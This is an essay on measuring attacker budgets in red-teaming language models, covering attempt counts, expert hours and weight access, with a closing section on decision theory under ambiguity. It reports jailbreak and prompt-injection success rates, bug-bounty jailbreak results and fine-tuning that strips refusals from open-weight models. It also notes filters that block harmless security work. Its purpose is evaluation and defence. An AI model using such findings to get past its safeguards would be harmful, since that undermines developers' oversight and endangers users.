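Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. A pixel budget is a single number, but an attacker's budget against a language model has several parts. The tester decides how many attempts and hours the attackers get, how skilled they are, and how much access they have to the system. Each of these acts as the size of an uncertainty set. An attacker with 100 attempts can do everything that an attacker with 10 can, so a larger budget never lowers the worst-case loss.

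These quantities cannot be converted into one another. An expert may find attacks in an afternoon that a crowd of amateurs misses in a million attempts, while the amateurs may stumble on others that the expert misses. One system can therefore do better than another against the amateurs but worse against the expert. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how AI agents assist with illegal tasks, limits both the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of conversation turns per strategy. It then records how soon the first success comes, because a plain success rate does not show how much effort the attack took.

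### Scoring a model by its worst draw

Attempts are the easiest part of an attacker's budget to count. Suppose a tester draws $k$ requests at random from the nominal mix, records the model's largest loss among them, and averages that loss over many repetitions. *New Measures for Performance Evaluation* (Cherny and Madan, 2009) gave the name MINVAR to a measure of this kind for trading results.

MINVAR is a coherent risk measure. Once the tester has drawn the $k$ requests, the largest loss among them is a worst case over a fixed set, so it satisfies all four axioms. Averaging over the possible draws preserves each axiom. The representation theorem then guarantees that MINVAR has an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution $Q$ with

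$$Q(S) \le 1 - (1 - P(S))^k \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ of requests.}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that $k$ random draws include at least one member of $S$. The tenth type of request has a nominal probability of 0.1, so its share can rise to $1 - 0.9^k$. Model A therefore scores

$$1 + 10\,(1 - 0.9^k) = 11 - 10 \times 0.9^k.$$

| Draws $k$ | Largest share of the tenth type | MINVAR of A | CVaR of A with $\alpha = 1/k$ | Score of B on both |
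|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.71 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 65% | 7.51 | 11 | 3 |

B overtakes A at $k = 3$, where each is judged by the worst of a customer's first three requests. A manager who doesn't know how to interpret a radius can probably say whether to judge the product that way.

The CVaR column is never lower than the MINVAR column, because the chance of drawing a member of $S$ at least once in $k$ draws is at most $k$ times $P(S)$. At $k = 10$, CVaR includes only the tenth type of request, while MINVAR also reflects the 35% of customers whose ten requests include none of that type.

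Like random changes to a picture, this measure suits accidents better than attackers. An attacker who knew about the tenth type would send only that type, which is the game-theoretic reason to plan differently for opponents than for accidents. In red-teaming, $k$ usually counts repeated attempts on a single target, where the same kind of attack may work on one attempt and fail on another.

### Why more attempts can change the ranking

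Red-teamers usually count a loss of 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails. The attack success rate at $k$ is the share of targets on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a target breaks with probability $\theta$ at each independent attempt, the chance that it breaks within $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-\theta)^k$. This probability is the MINVAR of the target's loss. Like adversarial training, the success rate at $k$ takes the worst case within each target and then averages over all targets.

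Suppose model F has a 0.1 probability of breaking on each attempt at any request, and model G always breaks on a tenth of requests and never on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Success rate against F | Success rate against G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish F from G. If G's weak spot covered 15% of requests instead of 10%, G would look worse than F with one attempt and better with two or more.

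F and G are the two extremes. Suppose the single-attempt success rate is $p$ and attempts are independent for each target. Because $(1-\theta)^k$ is a convex function of $\theta$, variation between targets can only lower the success rate at $k$ attempts, which lies between $p$ and $1 - (1-p)^k$. A 10% success rate at one attempt could therefore mean anything from 10% to 65% at ten.

Whether G is safer than F depends on what the attacker wants. G gives good protection against someone who needs the answer to one particular forbidden question. If any forbidden answer will do, and the attacker picks a new question at random each time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success against either model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) gives separate formulas for these two kinds of attacker. Someone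 who already knows G's weak questions needs only one attempt.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Feng and colleagues ran several automated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One attack had a lower success rate than another at a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. A tester who used the attack with the best single-attempt score as the worst case would have missed the attack that was stronger at 1,000 attempts.

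### Predicting a large budget from a small test

Few testers can afford thousands of attempts on every request. Feng and colleagues propose a method called SABER that predicts the success rate at a large budget from a small one. It assumes that the per-attempt success probability $\theta$ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}.$$

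Two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, fix its shape. A request survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Multiplying the density by this factor only raises $b$ by $N$, so the average has a closed form:

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\mathrm{B}(a,\, b+N)}{\mathrm{B}(a,\, b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}.$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR@}N$ is the attack success rate at $N$ attempts, $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function, which normalizes the density, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of unbroken requests would shrink exponentially with $N$ if every request had the same $\theta$, but with a Beta distribution it shrinks only as a power of $N$, because the easy requests break early and the hard ones remain.

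The exponent $a$ depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. A small $a$ means many such requests and a slow rise in the success rate. (Feng and colleagues describe a small exponent as rapid growth in risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

The version that usually predicted best starts from a measured success rate at a small budget $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

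Feng and colleagues estimate $a$ from the number of successes on each request, but two measured success rates are enough for a rough estimate. The Jailbreak-R1 attack broke GPT-4.1-mini on 83.65% of requests within 20 attempts and 93.3% within 50. The unbroken share fell from 16.35% to 6.7%, or 0.41 times its earlier value. Setting $(20/50)^a = 0.41$ gives $a \approx 0.97$. Going from 50 to 200 attempts should then multiply the unbroken share by $(50/200)^{0.97} \approx 0.26$, leaving 1.7% of requests unbroken. The predicted success rate is therefore 98.3%, compared with a measured rate of 98.8%.

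ADV-LLM, a different attack on the same model, succeeded on 66.9% of requests after 200 attempts and 75.2% after 1,000, so its exponent was only about 0.18. If the power law held that far, ADV-LLM would need almost eight million attempts per request to reach 95%. By the same rough calculation, Jailbreak-R1 would need about 70.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simple alternative, which takes each request's observed success rate at face value, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its weakness is that it assumes a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. At its worst, SABER understated the risk by about six points, predicting a success rate of 82.5% when the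 true rate was 88.6%.

The results also depended on the judge. One attack on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 97.6% of requests at 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. A tester may learn more by checking what the judge counts as a success than by extending the budget from 100 to 1,000 attempts.

The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually breaks, so Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests never break. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) fitted such a model to its own attack data, but the fit was still poor. Some requests broke on almost every attempt, a long tail broke only rarely, and many survived all 100 attempts, a pattern that a single Beta distribution could not represent. A test with 100 attempts cannot show whether a surviving request is unbreakable or breaks once in 100,000 attempts,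 but predictions for very large budgets depend on this difference.

### What 200 attempts showed about independence

Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that attack attempts can be far from independent draws with a common success rate. According to VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt against the model in a computer-use setting, where it operates a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

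About a fifth of the computer-use scenarios survived all 200 attempts. If every scenario had broken with probability 17.8% at each independent attempt, the success rate would have reached 79% after only eight attempts, and the chance of any given scenario surviving all 200 would have been practically zero.

One explanation is that the scenarios differ, as requests do for model G, and some resist this attacker altogether. Another is that attempts on the same scenario are similar, so the 200th adds little to the first ten. The published rates are consistent with both explanations. In the first case, the surviving scenarios may also withstand larger budgets, but in the second, a new kind of attack might break them quickly.

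Multiplying up from the single-attempt rate overstates the danger of 200 attempts, and reporting only the single-attempt rate understates it by a factor of more than four. Testers can avoid both errors by publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts.

### Budgets in the system cards of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Anthropic's version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. Anthropic gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts in its September card for Fable 5.1.

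| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

All three rates grow at least tenfold between 1 and 15 attempts. When successes are rare, each extra attempt adds almost its full probability of success to the total, so a reader who sees only the first column will think the systems are about ten times safer than a reader who sees only the last.

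OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% at 15 attempts on 1,810 attacks from the same benchmark, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures can't be ranked exactly because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic used its standard blocking filters but switched off its protections against prompt injection. For jailbreaks, which try to make a model give forbidden help directly, OpenAI reports a worst-case score for each attacker budget. The model passes at a budget of $n$ only if it resists all $n$ attacks.

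A benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, so they cannot adapt to a model's defences. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios themselves. It makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan has recently built a stronger version with longer and more varied training. The results below are for models that reason before answering and run without the extra filters that look for injected instructions.

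| Attacker | System | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses even though both attackers get 200 attempts. The size of the uncertainty set therefore depends partly on the attacker's skill, and a buyer who saw only the earlier test would have picked Opus 5. The tests compare whole systems rather than single models, because Anthropic's safeguards passed many of these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier test, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the Fable 5.1 requests that received a valid response.

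Successful attacks are also concentrated in certain scenarios here. If every attempt had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly break every scenario, but nine were never broken. The earlier attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against a third system, Claude Sonnet 5. At a uniform success rate, those successes would have been spread over about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only seven. In the 14 computer-use scenarios, five attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 looks safer when counting successful attempts and Opus 5 when counting broken scenarios, though differences this small may be noise.

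Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they will face, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Both are reasons to think the uncertainty set is larger than the evidence requires, and Anthropic states them next to the results instead of choosing a smaller budget.

Attack budgets vary from test to test, so a reader who wants to compare two cards has to compare the attackers first. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the spring 2026 benchmark figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which cover up to 100 attempts in 19 scenarios. The newer benchmark stops at 15 attempts. Anthropic's internal test of its safeguards against cyberattacks gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model, tells it when a filter has blocked a request and lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation.

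### Hours of expert time

People are slower than programs but invent new attacks, so tests with people often use hours as the budget. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, 16 researchers with doctorates had 40 hours, and testing revealed seven universal exploits, attacks that work across many different requests.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, can increase the time spent attacking a system. Anthropic ran one for an early version of its constitutional classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public trial of a later version in February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The early version had also refused many harmless requests, a problem the later version was meant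 to fix, so the two results come from different points on the trade-off between protection and usefulness.

If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. Ten people working full time put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. A bounty of this size is therefore strong evidence about what hobbyists could find but much weaker evidence about what a well-funded group could find, even before allowing for differences in skill.

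The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model, so it doesn't have to choose a budget. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in about ten minutes for the first model and in more than seven hours for the second, and they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Readers can compare these times with how long the attackers they worry about might keep trying. But the times depend on who did the testing, and a method that takes an expert seven hours to discover may take someone else minutes to copy.

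Anthropic considers this last point separately when it rates how severe a jailbreak is. Its four criteria are how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it.

### When the attacker can change the model

An attacker's access can matter more than their time. When a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can continue the training and remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't prevent this by filtering on its servers or suspending accounts. The relevant worst case is then the most dangerous model that somebody could make from the published one.

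Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated their worst-case risk by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high capability. It was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

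The test covers attackers with roughly the methods and computing power that OpenAI's team used in 2025. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the true set of attackers keeps growing as methods improve. A developer who plans to release weights therefore has reason to test with a larger attacker budget than one who can withdraw a model or add a filter later.

For closed models, developers approximate the same worst case with "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated online influence campaign. Over eight runs of each scenario at the highest difficulty, its median score was 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, while the fully trained version refused the task. An attacker who could run eight campaigns and keep the best would care about the maximum. The reported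 score therefore reflects worst-case access to the model but roughly typical luck across attempts, which readers can easily miss when a system card calls a result a worst case.

### From a tolerable risk to a number of attempts

A tester can also start from the risk that someone is willing to accept, for instance because an official threshold sets it, and calculate how large a test would have to be. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance that any of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds. If each succeeds with probability $p$, this requires

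$$1 - (1-p)^{10{,}000} \le 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le 0.000001 \text{ approximately.}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the tester needs $m$ attempts without a single success, where

$$(1-p)^m \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx 3 \text{ million.}$$

One success along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

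| Accepted chance of any success | Attacker's attempts | Highest acceptable rate per attempt | Failed attempts needed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 950 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 280,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

With a tolerance of 1%, the test needs about 300 times as many attempts as the attack it is meant to cover. A run of 200 failed attempts on a scenario is impressive by current standards, but it only rules out success rates above 1.5%, so it can't show that the risk is within 1% even for an attacker who gets one attempt.

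Published results fall well short of the last row. OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. If each attempt independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, an attacker making 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This rules out success rates above about 0.1%, but at 0.1% an attacker with 100 attempts would still have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

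Even three million failed attempts would not be enough if weaknesses cluster. Suppose the tester spreads the attempts evenly over 1,000 kinds of request, 3,000 for each, and attacks on one kind succeed 3 times in 10,000. The test has about a 41% chance of missing this weak spot, while an attacker who concentrates all 10,000 attempts on it has a 95% chance of succeeding. All these calculations also assume that the test attacks are as good as the real ones.

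### What fills the gap

Since testing alone cannot establish such low rates, developers combine several safeguards. OpenAI describes training models to refuse, running safety classifiers, detecting misuse later and acting against the people responsible. If three safeguards each let through 1% of attacks and failed independently, one attack in a million would get past all three. A tester could check each safeguard separately with about 300 attacks that all fail, or 900 in total, instead of the three million needed to test the safeguards together.

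The reduction comes entirely from assuming that safeguards fail independently, and the Fable 5.1 results are a reason to doubt that assumption. Anthropic's cyber classifier sent suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8, and in the stronger Shade test every successful prompt injection came through that model, so one safeguard had made another easier to defeat. Extra filters for injected instructions then reduced the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate safeguards would have given a much lower estimate of the risk than testing them together.

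A company can also shrink the attacker's budget. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account closed, most attackers manage only about ten tries. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of succeeding before closure is roughly

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 1\%.$$

The company then needs a per-attempt success rate of one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. About 3,000 failed attempts can establish this. But an attacker who can open 100 accounts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The safety case therefore depends on how well the company detects attacks and recognises returning customers, and a red team should test those abilities too. OpenAI also treats accounts it considers higher risk more strictly, so that the people most likely to attack face the most cautious version of the system.

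When doubts remain, a developer can set the safeguards to block more than the evidence strictly requires. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks for Claude Opus 5.5 while it works on reducing false alarms. This added robustness means the filters also block harmless work, mostly from people with legitimate security tasks, whose requests look most like attacks.

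Restricting access to one version of a model lets a company avoid imposing the same strong safeguards on every user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. The company is in effect using two uncertainty sets, one that includes anyone with an account and one that includes only approved organisations. The second set is smaller only if the approval process keeps attackers out and approved users protect their credentials, and testing the model cannot show whether either condition holds.

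## Whether aversion to unknown odds is rational

Red teams plan for the worst attack within a budget because attackers, unlike customers, look for weak spots. If a company ships model B in case the tenth type of request becomes more common, it gives up average performance to prepare for a mix of requests that nobody is trying to bring about. Decision theorists disagree about whether such caution is reasonable.

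Much of the dispute concerns a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a list of axioms acts as if they had a single probability distribution and maximised expected utility under it. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, rules out the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. A bet on black and a bet on red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Adding a prize of 10 for yellow to both bets should therefore leave the preference between them unchanged, but people typically switch.

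### When the evidence does not support one probability

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that violating the axioms can be more rational than inventing a probability. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause deaths, and nobody knows the probability of dying from either. The official could satisfy every axiom by picking two probabilities arbitrarily and choosing the best policy for them, but that would be a poor justification to give parents whose child had died.

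Good data do not always determine the odds. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The answers range from 25% to 53%, even though such calculators use data from many past patients.

Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities to avoid assuming anything does not help much either, because there are several ways to do it and they can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company enters a new market and knows nothing about the request mix there. If it treats every share of the tenth type from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the expected share is 50%, model A has an expected loss of 6, and the company ships B. If it treats the ten types as equally likely, the expected share is 10%, A has an expected loss of 2, and the company ships A.

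Savage's axioms permit either prior (the probabilities a person starts from). Gilboa and colleagues note that the axioms even permit certainty that smoking is harmless, and compare them to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a malicious person can satisfy by harming everyone alike. In their view, rational beliefs must also fit the evidence, and this requirement can conflict with consistency. Binmore (2017) also questions whether axioms that work well in one environment should apply in every environment, and compares the sure-thing principle to Euclid's parallel postulate.

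This is a good argument against inventing a prior, but it does not show that we should use the worst case instead. Gilboa and colleagues mention two common ways to decide without a prior: keep the default option unless there is good reason to change it, or prepare for the worst. They concede that neither is perfectly rational. If the company already runs A, it would keep A under the first rule and switch to B under the second. A team that wants B therefore has to explain why preparing for the worst should count for more than keeping the default, for instance because failures on the tenth type are hard to reverse.

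### A preference that reverses halfway

Al-Najjar and Weinstein made the case against ambiguity aversion in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), published in the same year and journal. They judge a choice by whether the person would regret it after seeing it analyzed, without learning any new facts. They examine two-stage decisions because the usual ambiguity-averse choices look harmless in a single decision.

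Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the balls are black, looks at it and announces that it isn't yellow. A person with a set of distributions can apply Bayes' rule to each of them separately, which is called prior-by-prior updating. If red had a probability of $r$ before the news, black now has a probability of

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + r}.$$

Since $r$ can be anything from 0 to 2/3, black's new probability lies between 1/3 and 1, and red's lies between 0 and 2/3.

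| Bet, paying 10 | Lowest expected payoff before the news | Lowest expected payoff after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

The preference reverses. "Red or yellow" was attractive because its chance of winning was exactly 2/3, since fewer red balls meant more yellow ones. After the news rules out yellow, the bet wins only on red, and the number of red balls is unknown.

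The reversal can cost the person money. Suppose they can have "black or yellow" for free, or pay 0.10 for a contract that pays 10 on yellow and otherwise lets them choose between red and black after the announcement. They plan to choose red, value the contract at 6.57 and buy it. When they hear that the ball isn't yellow, they switch to black. Whatever the colour of the ball, they have paid 0.10 for the "black or yellow" bet they could have had for free.

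People who foresee the switch will not buy the contract. But they would pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing the announcement, because they can keep a bet worth 6.67 if they don't hear it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should be embarrassed.

A third kind of person makes a plan and sticks to it, which avoids both problems but creates another. Suppose the contract pays nothing on yellow unless the person buys cover for a fee of 3. With the cover, the best plan is to choose red, worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. Without it, the best plan is to choose black, worth 3.33. The person therefore buys the cover and, if the ball isn't yellow, bets on red. If the fee were 4, they would decline the cover and bet on black. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, because the price of the cover determines their choice between red and black even though, by then, the money is gone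 and the cover is worthless.

To justify sticking to the plan, Hanany and Klibanoff proposed discarding the distributions that would lead someone to abandon it. The buyer discards every distribution that gave red a chance below 1/6 before the news, and afterward puts red's chance between 1/3 and 2/3. Someone who heard the same news about the same urn but didn't buy the cover puts it between 0 and 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such beliefs depend on what people wanted to do as well as on the facts.

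### The same reversal in a product

Suppose a company knows that the tenth type makes up exactly 10% of its requests. A third of requests come from phones, a third from tablets and a third from computers, but nobody knows how the tenth type divides among the three devices. A's expected loss is 2, so the company uses A.

An engineer then adds a router that uses the device type to pick the model with the lower worst-case loss for each request. All requests of the tenth type might come from phones, making up 30% of phone traffic, so A's worst-case loss on a phone request is 4, and the router picks B. The same reasoning applies to tablets and computers. Every request now goes to B, for an average loss of 3, even though A was known to average 2. The company would have done better if the router had not used the device type. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

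The mistake is to take the worst case separately for each device when the company cares about the total. The tenth type cannot make up 30% of requests on all three devices at once. The engineer should instead compare the worst cases of whole routing policies. Using A everywhere scores 2. Using B on phones and A elsewhere scores worse, at 2.67, because all requests of the tenth type could come from tablets. A everywhere is the best policy, and seeing the device does no harm.

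Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism therefore applies strongly to systems that recompute a worst case at each step, such as routers, agents and models that a company keeps retraining. It applies less to a team that trains one model for one uncertainty set and ships it, because that team makes no later choice that could reverse the first.

### Which principle to give up

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the reversals follow from a trade-off that specialists already knew about. A theory can have only two of three features:

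- It allows every kind of attitude to ambiguity.
- It judges each choice only by what can still happen (consequentialism).
- It always carries out the original plan (dynamic consistency).

Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to switch naively and end up with a sure loss. But a person who foresees the switch and refuses the news is weighing the value of information, which is positive even under ambiguity, against the value of committing to a plan. If that person is still comfortable with the choice after thinking it over, Siniscalchi sees no principle of rationality that requires them to be embarrassed by it.

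Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They argued that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a craving that reasoning cannot remove, whereas people construct their own way of handling uncertainty and can change it when it leads to bad decisions.

The company with the router can easily commit to a policy by fixing it in a configuration file, and it can still log the device for later analysis. This supports Siniscalchi's view that people refuse information because they value commitment, not because they dislike facts. It also supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint, since the company needs to commit only because its stepwise rule would otherwise lead it to a choice it knows is worse.

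In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with critics that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste does not make Ellsberg's choices rational. But he thinks people with imprecise beliefs can still have reason to prefer some choices because they are less arbitrary.

The argument uses a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god exists and −1 if none does. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. Each faith looks attractive on its own, but the evidence favours none of them, so choosing one amounts to choosing at random. With $m$ faiths, a random choice has an expected value of

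$$\frac{9}{m} - \frac{11(m-1)}{m} = -11 + \frac{20}{m}$$

if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so a secular life is better whether or not a god exists. A security team that could specialise against one of 30 equally speculative threats, with similar payoffs, would have the same reason to choose a general defence. If only one faith were available, the argument would not apply. Nehring concludes that a robust choice can legitimately depend on which other options are on offer.

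Sujoy Mukerji, one of the economists behind the smooth model, also defended the use of ambiguity models in economics. In *Rejoinder*, their reply to defenders of these models, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing real weaknesses in the standard approach, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The two critics therefore also accept that a single prior may have little justification, but they deny that a preference for known odds makes up for that.

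### Sets that never reverse

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition in 2003 under which prior-by-prior updating never upsets a plan. Take the probability of each possible piece of news from one distribution $P$ in the set, and the probabilities given that news from another distribution $Q$. The combination is

$$R(\omega) = P(E)\,Q(\omega \mid E) \quad \text{for each case } \omega \text{ in } E,$$

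where $E$ is the piece of news that case $\omega$ would produce. The set is rectangular if it contains every such combination.

The set for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular if the news is whether the ball is black, but not if the news is whether it is yellow. Let $P$ describe an urn with no red balls, where "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. Let $Q$ describe an urn with no yellow balls, where black has a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining these two probabilities gives black a probability of $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$, although a third of the balls are known to be black.

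A chooser could add all the missing combinations to the set, so that black's probability would range from 1/9 to 1. "Red or yellow" would then be worth 0 and "black or yellow" 3.33, both before and after the news. This removes the reversal, but only because the chooser now ignores the count of black balls and no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. The chooser could instead keep the original set and consider only news for which it is rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this leaves people without advice when they hear something as ordinary as "not yellow".

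In the router example, the enlarged set allows the tenth type to make up 30% of requests on all three devices at once. A then scores 4, so the company ships B from the start. Its choices are now consistent, but it accepts a guaranteed extra loss of 1 per request.

Engineers make the same trade in robust sequential decision-making, where an agent acts repeatedly and is unsure how its actions change the situation. Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) assume that the worst probabilities can be chosen separately for each situation and action. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular, and it lets a computer find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that without some assumption of this kind the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

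The price is extra caution. Suppose the ninth and tenth types together make up 30% of requests, in an unknown proportion that stays the same all day. A company runs A in the morning and A′, which is weak on the ninth type instead, in the afternoon. If the tenth type's share is $s$, the average loss is

$$\frac{(1 + 10s) + \big(1 + 10(0.3 - s)\big)}{2} = 2.5$$

for every $s$. A rectangular set allows the whole 30% to be of the tenth type in the morning and of the ninth type in the afternoon, which gives a loss of 4. The daily schedule beats B in the first calculation and loses to it in the second.

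If an attacker were sending those requests, 4 would be the right figure, because the attacker could change the mix at noon. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite work by Ozdenoren and Peck, who make a similar argument that the sensible way to update on news in a game against a hostile opponent depends on when and how often the opponent can move. A rectangular set is therefore accurate when an opponent can reset the unknown odds at every step, but overcautious when the odds stay fixed.

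### Nature and opponents

Suppose the owner of the urn fills it after hearing which colour a person has bet on, and leaves that colour out. Someone who predicts this will value the bet at zero, even using a single probability distribution and ordinary expected utility. Planning for the worst reply is good play against an opponent who gains when the other side loses.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept caution in such cases, and they use the same cases to explain why people avoid unknown odds in the laboratory. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, as when a dealer sells a used car. Distrusting such offers serves people well, and they carry the habit into experiments in which nobody can change the urn.

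Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy as evidence that aversion to unknown odds is a mistake. Some bets in the experiment had two stages with known odds, so participants had to multiply probabilities to value them. Of the participants who valued these bets correctly, 96% were indifferent between known and unknown odds, while 95% of the rest were averse to unknown odds.

This evidence is strong for urns but weaker for products. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that an urn is misleadingly simple, because symmetry between the colours suggests an obvious prior. A request mix in a new market has no such symmetry, so even someone who calculates perfectly with probabilities may not have good ones to start from.

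Several common cases in training and testing fall on different sides of the line.

| Case | What sets the odds | Reason to plan for the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Request mix in a new market | Customers who don't care which requests the model handles badly | Thin evidence or severe harm |
| Dust, blur and sensor noise | Chance | Thin evidence or severe harm |
| Badly served users leaving | Users pursuing their own interests | Little, if the company can predict who will leave |
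| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Attackers who search for weak spots | Ordinary game theory |
| Altered images sent to a content filter | Attackers who search for weak spots | Ordinary game theory |

The same method can belong in different rows, depending on how the network is used. Training against the worst change of up to 8/255 per colour value is a response to an opponent if people are trying to get banned pictures past a filter. If the network sorts holiday photographs, nobody is choosing the changes, so the designer needs another reason to train this way.

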